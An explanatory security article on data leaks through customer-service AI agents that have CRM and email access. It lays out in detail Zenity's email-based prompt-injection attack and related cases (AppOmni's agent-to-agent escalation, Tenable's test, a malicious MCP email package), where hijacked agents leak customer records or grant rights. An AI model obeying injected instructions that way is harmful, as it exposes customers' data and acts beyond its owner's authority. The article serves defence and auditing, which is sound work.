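# How AI agents with CRM and email access can leak customer data, and how to stop it

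## What a customer-service agent can read, look up and send

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools in several steps to complete a task. Companies that use agents to answer customers connect them to internal documents, outgoing email and the CRM (customer relationship management system), the database of a firm's customers, leads, deals and support cases. Customer data can leak through these connections without a break-in. For example, a stranger writes to the support address, and the agent reads the message, looks up customer records and emails them to the stranger, all within its permissions. The security term for this is exfiltration, which means moving data to a party not allowed to have it.

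### One honest email, step by step

Suppose a firm has 40,000 customer records in its CRM. Its support agent monitors an inbox that anyone can email. The agent's one knowledge source (a file or document collection that it searches for material to use in its answers) is a spreadsheet showing which employee owns which account. The agent also has one tool for looking up CRM records and another for sending email. This set-up mirrors the test agent in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, which security researchers modelled on a customer-service agent that Microsoft had shown in a promotional video.

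The office manager of a dental practice emails the firm to say that the latest invoice charges for twelve software licences when the practice has ten. The email's arrival is the trigger, the event that starts an agent run, so nobody at the firm needs to open it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the trigger sends the agent a message containing information about the event, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. The builder can add instructions to the same message, so the agent may receive the firm's directions for handling an email together with the email itself.

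The message goes into the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory. The window already holds a definition of each tool and the system instructions, in which the firm using the agent describes the agent's job. Everything that follows in the run goes into the same window.

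To find out who looks after the dental practice, the model now makes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function to run and gives its inputs. The model cannot run the function itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the firm's own application receives the request, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The application then sends the model the original messages again, along with the request and the result, and the model continues from there.

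The knowledge search returns one row with the account owner's name. The model then calls the CRM and gets the practice's record, which shows ten licences on the contract, twelve on the invoice, and notes from two old support cases. It drafts a reply that admits the mistake and promises a corrected invoice, then calls the email tool and fills in the recipient, subject and body. The application delivers the email to the office manager, with a copy to the account owner. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call.

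By then the window contains text from several hands.

| Step | Text that enters the context window | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | System instructions and tool definitions | The firm |
| Trigger | The email, with any handling instructions | The sender, and the firm |
| Knowledge search | A row from the account-owner file | The firm |
| CRM lookup | The customer's record and case notes | Staff, and customers whose messages or form entries the CRM stores |
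| Send-email call | Recipient, subject and body | The model |

### Why a stranger's instructions work

The model cannot reliably work out the last column of that table. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains why in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Models follow instructions in whatever text they receive, and they receive all of it as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words).

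Developers label the parts of the text a model receives. OpenAI's message format marks each message as system, developer, user, assistant or tool, and ranks them in that order when instructions conflict, so text returned by a tool comes last. But the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The labels are part of that text, and the model itself has to apply the ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

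*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) uses probes of a model's internal states to measure which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The probes were built from ordinary web text, with identical passages wrapped in each of five role labels, so they could pick up only the effect of the label. When the label and the writing style pointed to different roles, style dominated. The model internally represented text that imitated a more trusted role as that role, and gave it the same privileges. Other cues that an attacker can control, such as the text's position, had a similar effect. If this holds generally, labelling a customer's email as low-priority material gives weaker protection than the ranking of roles suggests.

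In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a form entry, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work on hostile prompts assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against test applications of their own. They also foresaw attacks on assistants that, much like a support agent, read email, access personal data and send email. They observed that the attacker may not have to script each step, because a model given only a goal can work out the steps itself.

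A user who types a hostile prompt into a chatbot is usually attacking their own session. They might get it to produce something its maker forbids, which embarrasses the maker but doesn't expose other people's data. Willison calls this jailbreaking and treats it as a separate problem. With indirect injection, the attacker needs no account or access to the agent's interface, and the agent runs with someone else's permissions. A support agent blurs the distinction slightly, because the hostile email itself starts the run, with no innocent user in between. The firm is still exposed, because the agent can see CRM data that the sender has no right to see.

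Not every attempt succeeds. The same model can respond differently to the same text, and developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by telling or training the model to ignore commands inside emails. Willison doubts that anyone can rely on such measures, because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways.

He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered on a web page runs as a database command. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands. Language models have no such separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that none will ever fully work. His view is more useful to a team running a support agent, because a team that has SQL injection in mind will expect a patch instead of asking how much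 damage a successful injection could do.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

That damage depends on the account the tools run under. Broadly, the agent can act with the permissions of the person using it, the employee who built it, or a service account the firm created for it.

Using the user's own sign-in is the safest option where it is available, because a user who cannot open a record cannot get the agent to open it either. Microsoft advises builders to require it wherever they must restrict data to particular people, and to share their own credentials only for low-risk or implicit access, such as fetching a weather forecast. That advice is hard to follow for a public inbox, because no user is signed in when an email arrives. In Copilot Studio, an agent that runs autonomously must use its builder's credentials for every trigger and action that needs a login. Microsoft warns that other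 people may then be able to reach data, or prompt actions, through those credentials. The default settings allow the use of builders' credentials. Administrators can forbid it, but Microsoft notes that agents that run in the background then fail, because nobody is present to sign in.

ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets, offers the service-account arrangement under the name "AI user". According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, such an agent keeps the same roles whoever starts it, and can succeed at tasks for which that person lacks the privileges. The company also warns that people often mistake its access control lists for limits on what an agent may do, when the lists only determine who may start it. Shortening the list of permitted users therefore doesn't reduce the records the agent can reach.

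Salesforce's equivalent is a "running user", and a new agent has no permissions until someone grants them. Even an agent with few permissions can leak data if it doesn't verify who is asking. Salesforce warns that if an agent identifies customers by email address, anyone who enters another person's address may get that person's information. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* therefore separates public actions, such as explaining a company policy, from private ones that require an authenticated customer. The firm that deploys the agent is responsible for configuring the authentication.

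The hypothetical firm's agent uses the CRM login of the operations manager who built it, because that was the easiest option. That login can read all 40,000 records, though the agent needed only one to answer the dental practice's question.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls a program in this position a "confused deputy", meaning that someone can trick it into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, which involved a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

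Hardy could not find any faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when they gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then held authority from both the user and the system, and had no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. The support agent is in much the same position. It holds the firm's authority over the CRM and takes requests from anyone who sends an email, and it became dangerous when someone connected the lookup tool.

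The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Hardy proposed giving the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, a reference that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so that a user's request could use only the capabilities that user had supplied. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he sees no such fix for them. By the time the model requests a record, the firm's instructions and the stranger's are already mixed in one context window. He recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's.

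Applied literally, the rule would disable the example agent. A member of the public has no right to query the CRM, so the agent would lose its lookup tool when it opened the dental practice's email, and the invoice would stay wrong. To keep both the protection and the service, the system needs checks in code outside the model. One way to do this is information-flow control, which labels data by its origin and by who may read it.

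### Three conditions for a leak

An agent that can be tricked can't necessarily leak data. In June 2025, Willison argued that the danger comes from combining three capabilities, which he named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. He argues that an attacker can easily get an agent with all three to fetch private data and send it to the attacker.

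In the example, the agent gets private data through the CRM lookup tool, which uses the operations manager's login. The account-owner file is also private, though less valuable.

Untrusted content comes in through the public inbox, but it can also come from the CRM, which is easier to overlook. A support case may contain the customer's original message word for word, and a sales lead may consist of whatever someone typed into a web form. Even if the firm closed the inbox and had employees question the agent directly, a CRM lookup could bring an outsider's text into the agent's context window.

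Stolen customer data leaves through the agent's email tool. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how an attacker gets the agent to call a legitimate tool with the stolen data in its inputs. In an email, the subject and body carry the data, and the recipient field determines where it goes. Anthropic's models with the largest context windows can generate up to 128,000 tokens in response to one request, so if a customer record takes 200 tokens, a single email could in principle hold around 600 records. Limits in the CRM or the mail system may well lower that number.

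An agent without an email tool may still be able to leak data. An outbound route is any way data can leave through the agent, including ticket replies, links and loaded images. In January 2025 the security group Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) explains how an outsider's email could make Copilot put private data into the web address of a link or image. The data could then reach the attacker's server without Copilot sending an email.

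Microsoft has since fixed that flaw. Willison observes that vendors have fixed most reported flaws of this kind, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. Vendors can do that for products they control, but the invented firm chose its own inbox, CRM connection and email tool and combined them, so it has to find and close the routes itself.

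## How one email extracted CRM records from a test agent

In early 2025 researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, attacked an agent that met all three of Willison's conditions. They had built it as a copy of one that the consulting firm McKinsey made in Copilot Studio and that Microsoft showed in a video in October 2024. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how McKinsey's agent works. It watches an inbox where clients send requests for work, looks up each client's earlier engagements, picks the best consultant for the case, and emails that consultant the request with the relevant background. It does this without help from staff.

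Zenity's copy was simpler but had the same open inbox, account-owner file and two tools as the invented firm's agent. The lookup tool retrieved customer records from Salesforce. The agent's job was to pass each request to the right support representative, and the researchers checked that it did this properly before they attacked it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue (2026) divides the attack into 14 steps under the case number AML.CS0037. Zenity's own posts describe four emails, which the researchers used to obtain, in order, the name of the knowledge source, a list of the tools, the contents of the file and the CRM records. A single email extracted the CRM records, but the researchers wrote it using what they had learned from the earlier replies.

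### Finding an inbox that an agent reads

In MITRE's version, the attacker first finds customer support addresses on the target's website, then emails them and checks the automatic replies for signs of an AI agent. Next, the attacker sends the inbox a test message that instructs any agent reading it to reply to a different address. Because an ordinary auto-reply goes back to the sender, a reply at the other address is good evidence that an agent is present and has followed a stranger's instructions. The attacker also infers from that reply that incoming email triggers the agent and that the agent has a tool for sending email, which MITRE counts as two separate steps.

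This stage depends on a design choice that let anyone trigger the agent. Zenity Labs advises builders to specify the exact addresses whose emails can start a run, and calls listening to every email "a recipe for disaster". The advice suits an agent that serves a known group of business clients, but the invented firm would find it harder to follow because new customers also need to be able to write to its inbox.

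Zenity tested this stage less than the others because its researchers owned the inbox and didn't need to search for it. Sharbat assumes that an attacker has already found one. Zenity separately looked for possible targets and, at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, reported more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that interact with the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. The figure doesn't show how many of them read an open inbox or can reach a CRM.

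### Getting the agent to describe itself

The researchers could now question the agent by email and read its answers in their own inbox. They reworded the test message to ask for the names of the agent's knowledge sources, and it replied with the name of the account-owner file. When they sent a nearly identical email asking about its tools, the agent listed and described them, including the one that retrieves Salesforce records. It also disclosed the name of the internal tool that Copilot Studio agents use to search their knowledge sources.

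The researchers wrote both emails to look like a correction from whoever sets up the agent. The emails' success fits the findings of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

The design flaw was that the agent would disclose its configuration to anyone. The model could always repeat the tool definitions because they were in its context window. A builder can tell the model to keep them secret, but it may not follow that instruction either.

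Knowing the configuration helped the researchers because they could name the file and the Salesforce tool in their later emails. Hiding it would probably not have stopped them, because an attacker can ask for customer records without knowing which tool retrieves them and leave the model to work out the steps.

The researchers also knew a little more than a stranger would. In Sharbat's published version, the email about knowledge sources already named the internal search tool, although Sharbat presents the name as something learned from the later reply. The advantage was probably small, because anyone with access to Copilot Studio can build an agent and question it the same way.

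### Collecting the records

The researchers used what they had learned to write new instructions, and the agent carried out two retrievals. In one, they asked for every row and field of the account-owner file. A few seconds later the agent emailed them the whole file, which had about 10 rows. Zenity estimates that the same method could extract about 100 rows per round from a larger file. In the other retrieval, the researchers told the agent to fetch all the Salesforce records and received dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit into one email.

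Zenity published one email's worth of records from a simplified test system. However, a heading in its post refers to the company's entire CRM, and MITRE writes that the agent retrieved all the records in it.

An attacker would need 400 emails to copy the invented firm's 40,000 records at 100 records per email, or 800 emails at 50 per email. The agent would also have to fetch a different batch each time, which Zenity did not demonstrate. But leaking even several dozen customers' records to a stranger would be a serious data breach for most firms, and Zenity describes no limit on how many emails the attacker could send.

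The agent could collect the records because its lookups were unrestricted. To route a request, it needed only one row of the file and one customer's records, but its tools accepted a request for everything. No code checked whether the requested records belonged to the customer who had written in. The model decided how much to retrieve based on text from the attacker. If the CRM tool had returned only records belonging to the sender's account, the same email would have extracted little or nothing.

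### Emailing the records out

In the last of the 14 steps, the agent put the records in the body of an email and sent it to the address the researchers had supplied. MITRE lists this technique as AML.T0086.

Nobody had to open the hostile email, click a link or approve the reply. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click, though the term also covers attacks that need a user's unwitting help, such as those exploiting EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to MITRE, the EchoLeak email had no effect until the user next asked Copilot something. Zenity's agent started work as soon as the email arrived, so an attacker could choose when the attack ran, and no employee was watching.

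This final step was possible because the model could choose the recipient. The replica normally emailed a colleague listed in the account-owner file, so a rule in the email tool that allowed only company addresses would have blocked the theft without interfering with normal work. The invented firm could not use this rule, because its agent has to answer the dental practice and other customers at outside addresses.

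### Microsoft's fix

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the report a week later, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March, and issued a fix on 24 April, 62 days after the report. Zenity tested the fix the next day and found that it worked. On 28 April Microsoft awarded Zenity an $8,000 bounty and classified the flaw as critical, with information disclosure as its impact. Zenity published its account that summer.

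Microsoft did not tell Zenity exactly what it had changed. Zenity inferred from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that blocks incoming text that looks like a prompt injection. Zenity and MITRE warn that differently worded emails may still work, which is a general weakness of classifiers.

If Zenity's inference is right, Microsoft blocked the emails but did not change how such agents are designed. A builder could still let any sender trigger an agent, give it unrestricted lookups and let the model fill in the recipient. The fix therefore gives the invented firm some protection against copies of Zenity's attack, but the firm would have to change those settings itself.

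### How strong the evidence is

Zenity never attacked McKinsey's real agent, which may have had protections that a promotional video wouldn't show. The demonstration is much better evidence about Copilot Studio, because the researchers used the real platform with a real connection to Salesforce, and Microsoft confirmed their findings.

Zenity also has a commercial interest in alarming results. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, a specialist in Microsoft's business software is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because too many are hyped to promote a company, but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. That seems reasonable, since Microsoft had little to gain from paying for a report of a flaw in its own product and rating the flaw critical. The dates and the rating come from Zenity's published timeline.

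MITRE's entry adds less independent support than it may seem to, because its only two references are Zenity's own posts. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) also credits Zenity with helping to develop the agent techniques MITRE added that September, including AML.T0086.

Zenity shows emails that worked but doesn't report how many attempts it made. The test therefore shows that an outsider can extract records from this kind of agent by email, but not how reliably this works.

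Other researchers have produced similar results on different software, which is better corroboration. In June 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, demonstrated an attack through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. According to MITRE, the researchers used a public portal to submit a support ticket containing instructions. A support engineer then used Anthropic's Claude, which had access to the ticket system, to help resolve it. Claude collected details from other tickets and posted them in a reply that the researchers could read. This attack needed an employee to ask Claude for help, but the employee did nothing unusual.

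In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews got Lenovo's public support chatbot to write a reply containing hidden code, then asked to speak to a person. When a support worker opened the chat, the code sent the worker's session cookie, which keeps a user signed in, to the researchers' server. An attacker with a valid cookie might have been able to enter the support system and read customers' conversations. Lenovo acknowledged the problem and reported taking corrective action. The method differs from Zenity's, but the case shows that weaknesses of this general kind also exist in publicly released products.

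Zenity later extracted CRM data from Salesforce's Agentforce through a public web form, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

### What criminals are known to have done

All these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. MITRE nevertheless gives AML.T0086 its highest maturity rating, "Realized", which means that a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident. This does not necessarily mean that criminals have done what Zenity did. The two lower ratings are "Feasible", for techniques that have worked in a research setting, and "Demonstrated", for those that have worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system.

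The rating applies to a technique that covers both attackers who manipulate a model into misusing a legitimate tool, as Zenity did, and attackers who supply a malicious tool. In May 2026, MITRE listed five cases under the technique. Four were exercises, including Zenity's and Cato's, and the only real incident involved a malicious tool.

That incident involved a software package published in 2025 under the name of Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. The package let AI agents send email through Postmark using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The early versions were legitimate, and the package reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. The publisher then released a version that secretly sent the publisher a copy of every outgoing email. Organisations that installed the update and kept using the tool exposed everything they sent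 through it, which may have included client lists and private information about clients.

This was a real theft through an agent's email tool, and the invented firm could suffer the same kind of theft if it installed the wrong package. However, the attacker didn't need to trick the model, and closing the public inbox would have made no difference. In its July 2026 release, MITRE still rated other parts of Zenity's chain as only "Demonstrated", including getting an agent to reveal its configuration and to collect data through its knowledge sources and tools. MITRE also records no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak outside research.

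Real attackers have attempted indirect prompt injection. Google studied a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages crawled each month and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten live examples that the security company Forcepoint found. One tried to steal API keys, the credentials that programs use to access online services. Another contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment.

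Both companies also found harmless examples, such as pranks, and neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Both found attempts, but neither reported a confirmed theft. Their findings come from public web pages, and a web crawl cannot detect a hostile message in a private support inbox, so Google's figure is a poor guide to how often criminals try an attack like Zenity's.

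Zscaler, another security company, found a website that offered a fake Python library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler gave a test agent browsing and payment tools and tried it with 26 models, four of which made the payment. Zscaler also looked for signs that the attack had succeeded outside the test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount the website requested, so there was still no confirmed victim. The results varied by model, so Zenity's emails might not have worked on every agent either.

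Criminals are showing more interest in these methods. The security company Bitsight found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 underground forums rose by 67% between February and August 2026 (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, 2026). That figure counts discussions of all three topics together, so it doesn't measure the increase in actual injection attacks. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

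Malicious tools like the fake Postmark package are also becoming more common. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Bitsight studied forum members who were examining a campaign with about 7,600 fraudulent software repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents.

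Some reports of breaches by AI agents concern a different threat, in which the agent belongs to the attacker. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* describes a report to Spain's data protection agency that an AI agent had broken into a company's system, altered personal data and gained access to invoices. The agency was still investigating, and the article does not indicate that anyone had hijacked one of the company's own agents.

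Neither MITRE's May 2026 list nor any of these other reports includes a confirmed theft of CRM records through prompt injection in an email. In 2025 Google told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely used prompt injection, and that may still be true of attacks on support inboxes.

However, victims might not notice this kind of theft. The agent would use permissions the firm gave it, and the data would leave in an email sent by the firm's own tool. Office 365 for IT Pros says the one log entry for 500 stolen Salesforce records would be very hard to find. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. A firm can learn more by checking who can trigger its agents, which records the agents can retrieve and where they can send those records.

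## Finding exposed agents and cutting the records they can reach

A firm can only check the agents it knows about, and employees can build agents without telling the security team. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates a risky agent.

Administrators can use Microsoft Defender, a security product, to list agents built on Microsoft's platforms. According to Microsoft, Defender's AgentsInfo table records each agent's triggers, data sources, tools, permissions, sign-in arrangements and connected agents. Since 1 July 2026 this has required a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents.

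The table can include agents from some other vendors, but it may well omit a script that a developer connected to the CRM with an API key. The CRM's list of logins and connected applications is a good cross-check, because any agent that reads customer records has to sign in somehow.

For each agent, the auditor records what can start it, what text it reads, what data it can read, every way it can send data out, the identity it runs under, and which other agents it can call. Adding a column for what the job requires also helps. Here is the result for the invented firm's agent and the dental practice's invoice question.

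| What to list | What the agent has | What the invoice question needed |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers and inputs | Any email to the public inbox, plus case notes and form entries that outsiders wrote | One customer's email |
| Readable data | All 40,000 CRM records and the whole account-owner file | One record and one row |
| Outbound routes | Email to any address, with the recipient, subject and body left to the model | One reply to the customer, copied to the account owner |
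| Identity | The operations manager's CRM login | An account that can read licence and invoice details |
| Other agents it can call | None that the firm set up, but nobody has checked the platform's defaults | None |

An inventory tool can fill in only part of the middle column. It can show that the agent has a CRM connection, but someone has to open the CRM to find out how many records the operations manager's login can read.

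OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds an accountable owner and a business purpose to the list. OpenAI also advises firms to test tools in combination. Reviewing one tool at a time would have revealed no problem at the invented firm, since support agents normally look up customers and send email. Firms also need to repeat the audit, because an update can give a read-only connector the ability to change records. OpenAI recommends blocking any new action of this kind until its owner has reviewed it.

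### What Microsoft's queries catch

The same February 2026 Microsoft article described ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio and pointed to ready-made Defender searches for them, called hunting queries. Three of the ten directly concern the theft of CRM records by email: agents that require no authentication, can email data out, or run on their builder's credentials. If the invented firm had built its agent in Copilot Studio, the relevant queries would have given mixed results.

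| Query | Would it flag the support agent? |
|---|---|
| No Authentication Required | Only if the builder had also turned off sign-in for people who chat with it |
| Sending email to AI-controlled input values | Yes, if it uses Outlook's standard send action and the builder preset none of the inputs |
| Sending email to external mailboxes | No, because the model chooses the address during the run |
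| Published Agents with Author Authentication | It should, because the agent runs on its builder's login |

The authentication query checks the sign-in setting for people who chat with the agent. Defender records triggers in a separate column, so an agent could require chat users to sign in and still act on emails from any stranger.

Microsoft's published query for AI-controlled inputs comes closest to finding agents like Zenity's, but it returns an agent only if the model chooses which tools to use, the email tool is Outlook's standard send action, and the builder left every input for the model to fill in. If the operations manager had set the subject line and left only the recipient open, the query would have missed the agent. It would also miss an agent that sends from a shared mailbox, as a support team's agent is quite likely to do, because that action has a different name.

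Microsoft's *Copilot Studio AI Agents - Sending email to external mailboxes* covers shared mailboxes and several other mail services, but it compares the firm's own domains with addresses the builder typed into the configuration. If the model picks the recipient, there is no address to compare. So neither email query flags an agent whose subject line is fixed but whose recipient is left to the model, even though that agent could send records anywhere.

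Microsoft wrote these versions of the queries for an older table that AgentsInfo has since replaced. It promised to update its queries for the new table, but firms that saved their own copies have to update those themselves. The newer versions may catch more. Whatever they return, someone should read the configuration of every agent that can send email.

If a query finds an agent running on its builder's login, Microsoft recommends switching the agent to the user's credentials or a system account. Only a system account suits a public inbox. The operations manager would still have to supply the login, but it could be for a CRM account that the firm creates for this agent alone, limited to the access listed in the last column of the audit table.

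Microsoft's list also includes agents that nobody uses and agents whose owner has left, and Microsoft has queries for finding both. A published agent keeps working after everyone has forgotten it, so an abandoned trial version of the support agent could be as useful to an attacker as the real one.

### Agents that recruit other agents

The last row of the audit table is easy to get wrong because an agent may be able to use tools that nobody gave it. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found an example in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, made two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents available to an administrator. One read and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records.

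Costello also created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. Costello then filed a ticket as that user, with instructions in the description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the text of another ticket, which the user had no right to see, into the new one.

When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, the agent followed the instructions. It could not update records itself, so the software found the second agent and assigned the update to it. The user then opened their own ticket and read the confidential text. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and, on a system with outgoing email set up, to email the contents of records externally.

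ServiceNow's default settings had connected the two agents without anyone intending it. They put agents on the same team when a firm deploys them to the same chat channel, and make agents discoverable when someone publishes them. Both language models that a customer could choose supported this discovery. The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the work, so the restrictions on the ticket's author did not limit them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

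According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The reply is defensible in a narrow sense, because each agent did only what its settings allowed. But customers have to change those settings themselves, since ServiceNow won't patch behaviour it intended. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists AppOmni's finding as risk research, not as an incident.

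AppOmni recommends dividing agents into separate teams, each with only the agents one task needs, and having a human supervise any tool that changes records or sends email. When listing the support agent's tools, an auditor should include the tools of every agent it can call. The auditor should also list any place where an agent can write and an outsider can read as an outbound route. In Costello's main test, the data left through a ticket, and the agents sent no email.

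### Meta's Rule of Two

The completed table helps a firm decide which agents may run without supervision. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out a simple test, under which an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context window, the agent must not act without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but widened the third condition to cover an agent that cannot send anything but could, for example, cancel a customer's contract on a stranger's instructions.

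The support agent has all three properties. Meta suggests ways to remove each one from a similar agent, a personal email assistant. That assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, but the invented firm can't use this fix because it has to accept mail from new customers. The firm could remove B by disconnecting the CRM, but the agent could then only explain company policies, not correct the dental practice's invoice.

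The remaining option is to limit C. Meta suggests letting the agent send email only to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft. This is the most realistic choice for the invented firm, though checking drafts takes staff time that the agent was meant to save. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and a busy support inbox nearly fits that description.

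The rule also does not account for how much data an agent can read. An agent has property B whether it can read one customer's licence count or 40,000 complete records. Meta lists excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the data and actions that its task requires. Meta also warns that people may approve a warning without reading it. If an employee approves a hostile draft this way, the leak is much worse if the draft contains a hundred customers' records rather than one.

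Firms can also apply the rule too narrowly by checking each agent on its own. AppOmni's ticket-reading agent had only properties A and B, so it would have passed, but together with the record-management agent it had all three. The rule only works if the firm also counts the abilities of every other agent that the one being checked can reach.

Who gives the approval also matters. Another of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that searches the web, holds the user's private information, and asks a human to confirm before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. If the customer is the one confirming, this step protects them from a hostile website but doesn't protect the travel company from a customer who is attacking it.

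### Why an identity check in the prompt is not access control

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which the security company's researchers built an AI travel agent in Copilot Studio and connected it to a SharePoint file of fictitious customers and credit card details. The agent could create, read and update reservations. According to Tenable's press release, reproduced in KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*, it had strict instructions to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

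The researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25 and got the credit card information for all three. They describe this as a straightforward request with no trick. The agent did refuse to list its tools until they rephrased the question to look like instructions. They were also able to reduce the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because the agent's permission to edit reservations included the price field.

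The identity check existed only as text in the prompt, so it depended on the model to apply it. The tool that read reservations accepted any reservation number from anyone. With real access control, the customer would sign in and the tool would reject every reservation that belonged to someone else, even if the model requested it. Tenable's test shows that a plain request can get past the prompt rule, which makes the rule weak protection for credit card numbers even if it usually works. The test doesn't show how likely such an attack is to succeed, because Tenable tested only one agent of its own and does not report how often its requests worked.

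The researchers had also tried to limit each customer to seeing one reservation at a time by choosing a tool that fetches one item instead of several. The model called the tool repeatedly and put all the results in one message. A firm that wants to limit how many records an agent can fetch in a run therefore has to count them across all the calls in that run.

### Permissions for CRM lookups, from strongest to weakest

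OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For customer records, that means in the CRM itself or in the code that queries it. A good way to rank the options is by what an attacker with complete control of the model could still get.

The strongest option is to return only the requester's own records. Code outside the model identifies the sender, finds their account and passes the account number to the CRM. The lookup tool has no input for a customer's name or number, so the model can request an invoice but cannot choose whose. If a stranger hijacked the agent while it was handling a dental practice's request, they would get only that practice's records. An email from an unknown address would return nothing.

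This depends on identifying the sender correctly, but anyone can put a false address on an email. ServiceNow fixed a related flaw in October 2025. AppOmni found that the code linking people to their accounts relied on just an email address. An attacker who also had a secret that was the same across the whole platform could act as any user and bypass multi-factor authentication. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

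A customer portal with a proper sign-in is a safer way to identify customers. If the firm wants to keep answering by email, it can have its mail server check that each message came from the domain in its sender address, and it can send account details only to the address already on file. Neither measure helps if someone has broken into the customer's mailbox.

Fixed query templates are the next best option. The tool replaces general search with a few prepared queries, such as one that returns the licence count and latest invoice for one account. A request for the whole database fails because no template allows it. But if the model fills in the account number, an attacker can try one number after another, much as Tenable's researchers did with reservation numbers.

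Field limits reduce what each record reveals. To answer the dental practice, the agent needed only two licence counts and the account owner's name, not phone numbers or old case notes. A leak would still affect the same number of customers, but it would do less harm. Removing the case notes also keeps a good deal of text written by outsiders out of the context window.

Row limits cap the number of records an agent can retrieve per run. One record is enough for most support questions, and a limit of five leaves room for a customer with several accounts. A company that manages twenty dental practices would exceed that limit, and the agent would have to pass the company's question to an employee.

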